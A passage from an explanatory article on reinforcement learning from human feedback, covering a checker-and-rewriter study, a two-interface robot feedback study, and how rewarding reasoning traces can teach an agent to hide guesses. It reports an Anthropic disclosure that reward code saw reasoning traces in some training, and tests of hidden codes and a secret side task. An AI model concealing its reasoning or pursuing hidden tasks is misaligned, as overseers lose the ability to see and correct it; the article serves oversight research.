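When the researchers rewarded the model only for scoring well with the checker, as RLHF rewards a model only for scoring well with the reward model, accuracy eventually fell below 20% in the early rounds. The full method avoids this because it also uses the correct answer to every problem, so it works only on tasks where those answers are known.

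Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate, so Kim and Lee split the work between two models. One is trained only to solve problems correctly, and the other rewrites the solutions to make them easy to check. The rewriting model is penalized for making a solution convincing when the solver's answer was wrong. In their experiments with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with roughly the same method as Kirchner and colleagues used.

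The researchers didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They suspect that part of the tax arose because the single model couldn't reason before writing its solution. The reasons a rewritten solution gives for accepting the answer may have little to do with how the solver found it.

### Training a robot through two interfaces

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people give feedback through two different interfaces, trained a model on each set of labels, and compared the results. Most interface studies do not make this comparison.

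One screen showed the usual comparison of two video clips. The other showed all the clips in a circular chart, grouped by similar behaviour. The evaluator picked two groups, removed any clips that didn't belong, and chose the better group. A choice between a group of eight and a group of five produced eight labelled pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The researchers had tried using all 40 possible pairs, but the resulting models often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

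Ten people with reinforcement learning experience used each of the two screens for 21 minutes to teach a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right. The simulator had a true score for this task, but the training didn't use it.

| | Pairs of clips | Groups of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Labels collected | – | 86.7% more |
| Labels that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

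The group screen led to a better robot in seven of the ten cases and produced the four best robots overall. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, and if the two screens were equally good, the group screen would still win seven or more of ten cases 17% of the time by chance.

If the improvement is real, the two-point difference in label errors probably explains little of it. The group screen also produced far more labels and let people choose informative comparisons. For example, early in training, a robot that learns only that standing is better than lying down may stand still, so it helps to show that crawling forward is better than lying still. A study that measured only label accuracy would have found the two screens nearly equal.

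The paper's headline figure, a 69% improvement, comes from simulated evaluators. Those given the group screen chose comparisons using the true scores, which real people don't have. When the researchers gave every method the same number of labels, the group screen's advantage over pairs was no longer significant.

Participants found the group screen more demanding, and one careless click on it can create eight wrong labels. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and doubt that the chart would scale to language models, but the experimental design would still work for them. A team could collect labels on the same answers through two displays, train a reward model on each set, and have each reward model pick the best of 16 new answers to questions with known solutions. This takes much less compute than full training, but it is a weak test of whether a model could learn to exploit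 the labels.

### Reading a reasoning trace and rewarding it

Rewarding the model for what a trace contains changes the model and can make later traces less informative, whereas reading a trace during an investigation leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose the day-trip agent writes, "I can't find the youth price, so I'll assume $25", and the scoring system penalizes it for this sentence. The agent can avoid the penalty by finding the price or by guessing without saying so. Training may encourage either, but guessing silently takes less work. If the agent learns to do that, its traces will look better, but it will still be guessing, and evaluators will no longer see the sentence that revealed it. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that training a trace to be readable could lower accuracy and help a model hide its intentions, which is one reason they suggest a separate rewriting model.

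An interface can create this pressure by accident. Evaluators who see a trace will probably give lower ratings to answers whose traces include an admission of guessing. If the reward model then scores the trace along with the answer, such admissions lower the reward. It is safer to give the reward model the request, the sources, the final answer and perhaps the log of actions, but not the trace. The log records what the agent did, so an agent that never opened the price page can't avoid a penalty by leaving a sentence out of its trace.

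Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to reasoning traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with them can't isolate the error's effect.

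The company doesn't know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning. It thinks the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. Where a program checked only a finished spreadsheet, the trace may not have affected the score. But in some cases reward models received the traces, which could have affected their scores.

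In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model did no worse, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding a code in its wording, but the test can't show whether it leaves things out. In another test, the model had to complete a secret side task without revealing it. It succeeded in about 3.8% of cases with long traces, compared with roughly zero for earlier models, though nothing links this rise to the error.

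Outside safety researchers welcomed the disclosure but criticised the process behind it. They pointed out that Anthropic had exposed traces by mistake before, and argued that the same carelessness with a more capable model could make its safety assessments misleading. The immediate damage is limited because Anthropic's case for the model's safety doesn't depend on its traces being complete.

The critics also argued that the error would have been easy to find. If 8% of episodes are affected, someone who reads the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes is almost certain to see a trace. For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, so a team also needs an automatic check. The check can rerun the reward code on stored episodes with only the trace changed. If the scores change more than they do between two runs on identical input, the trace is affecting the reward.
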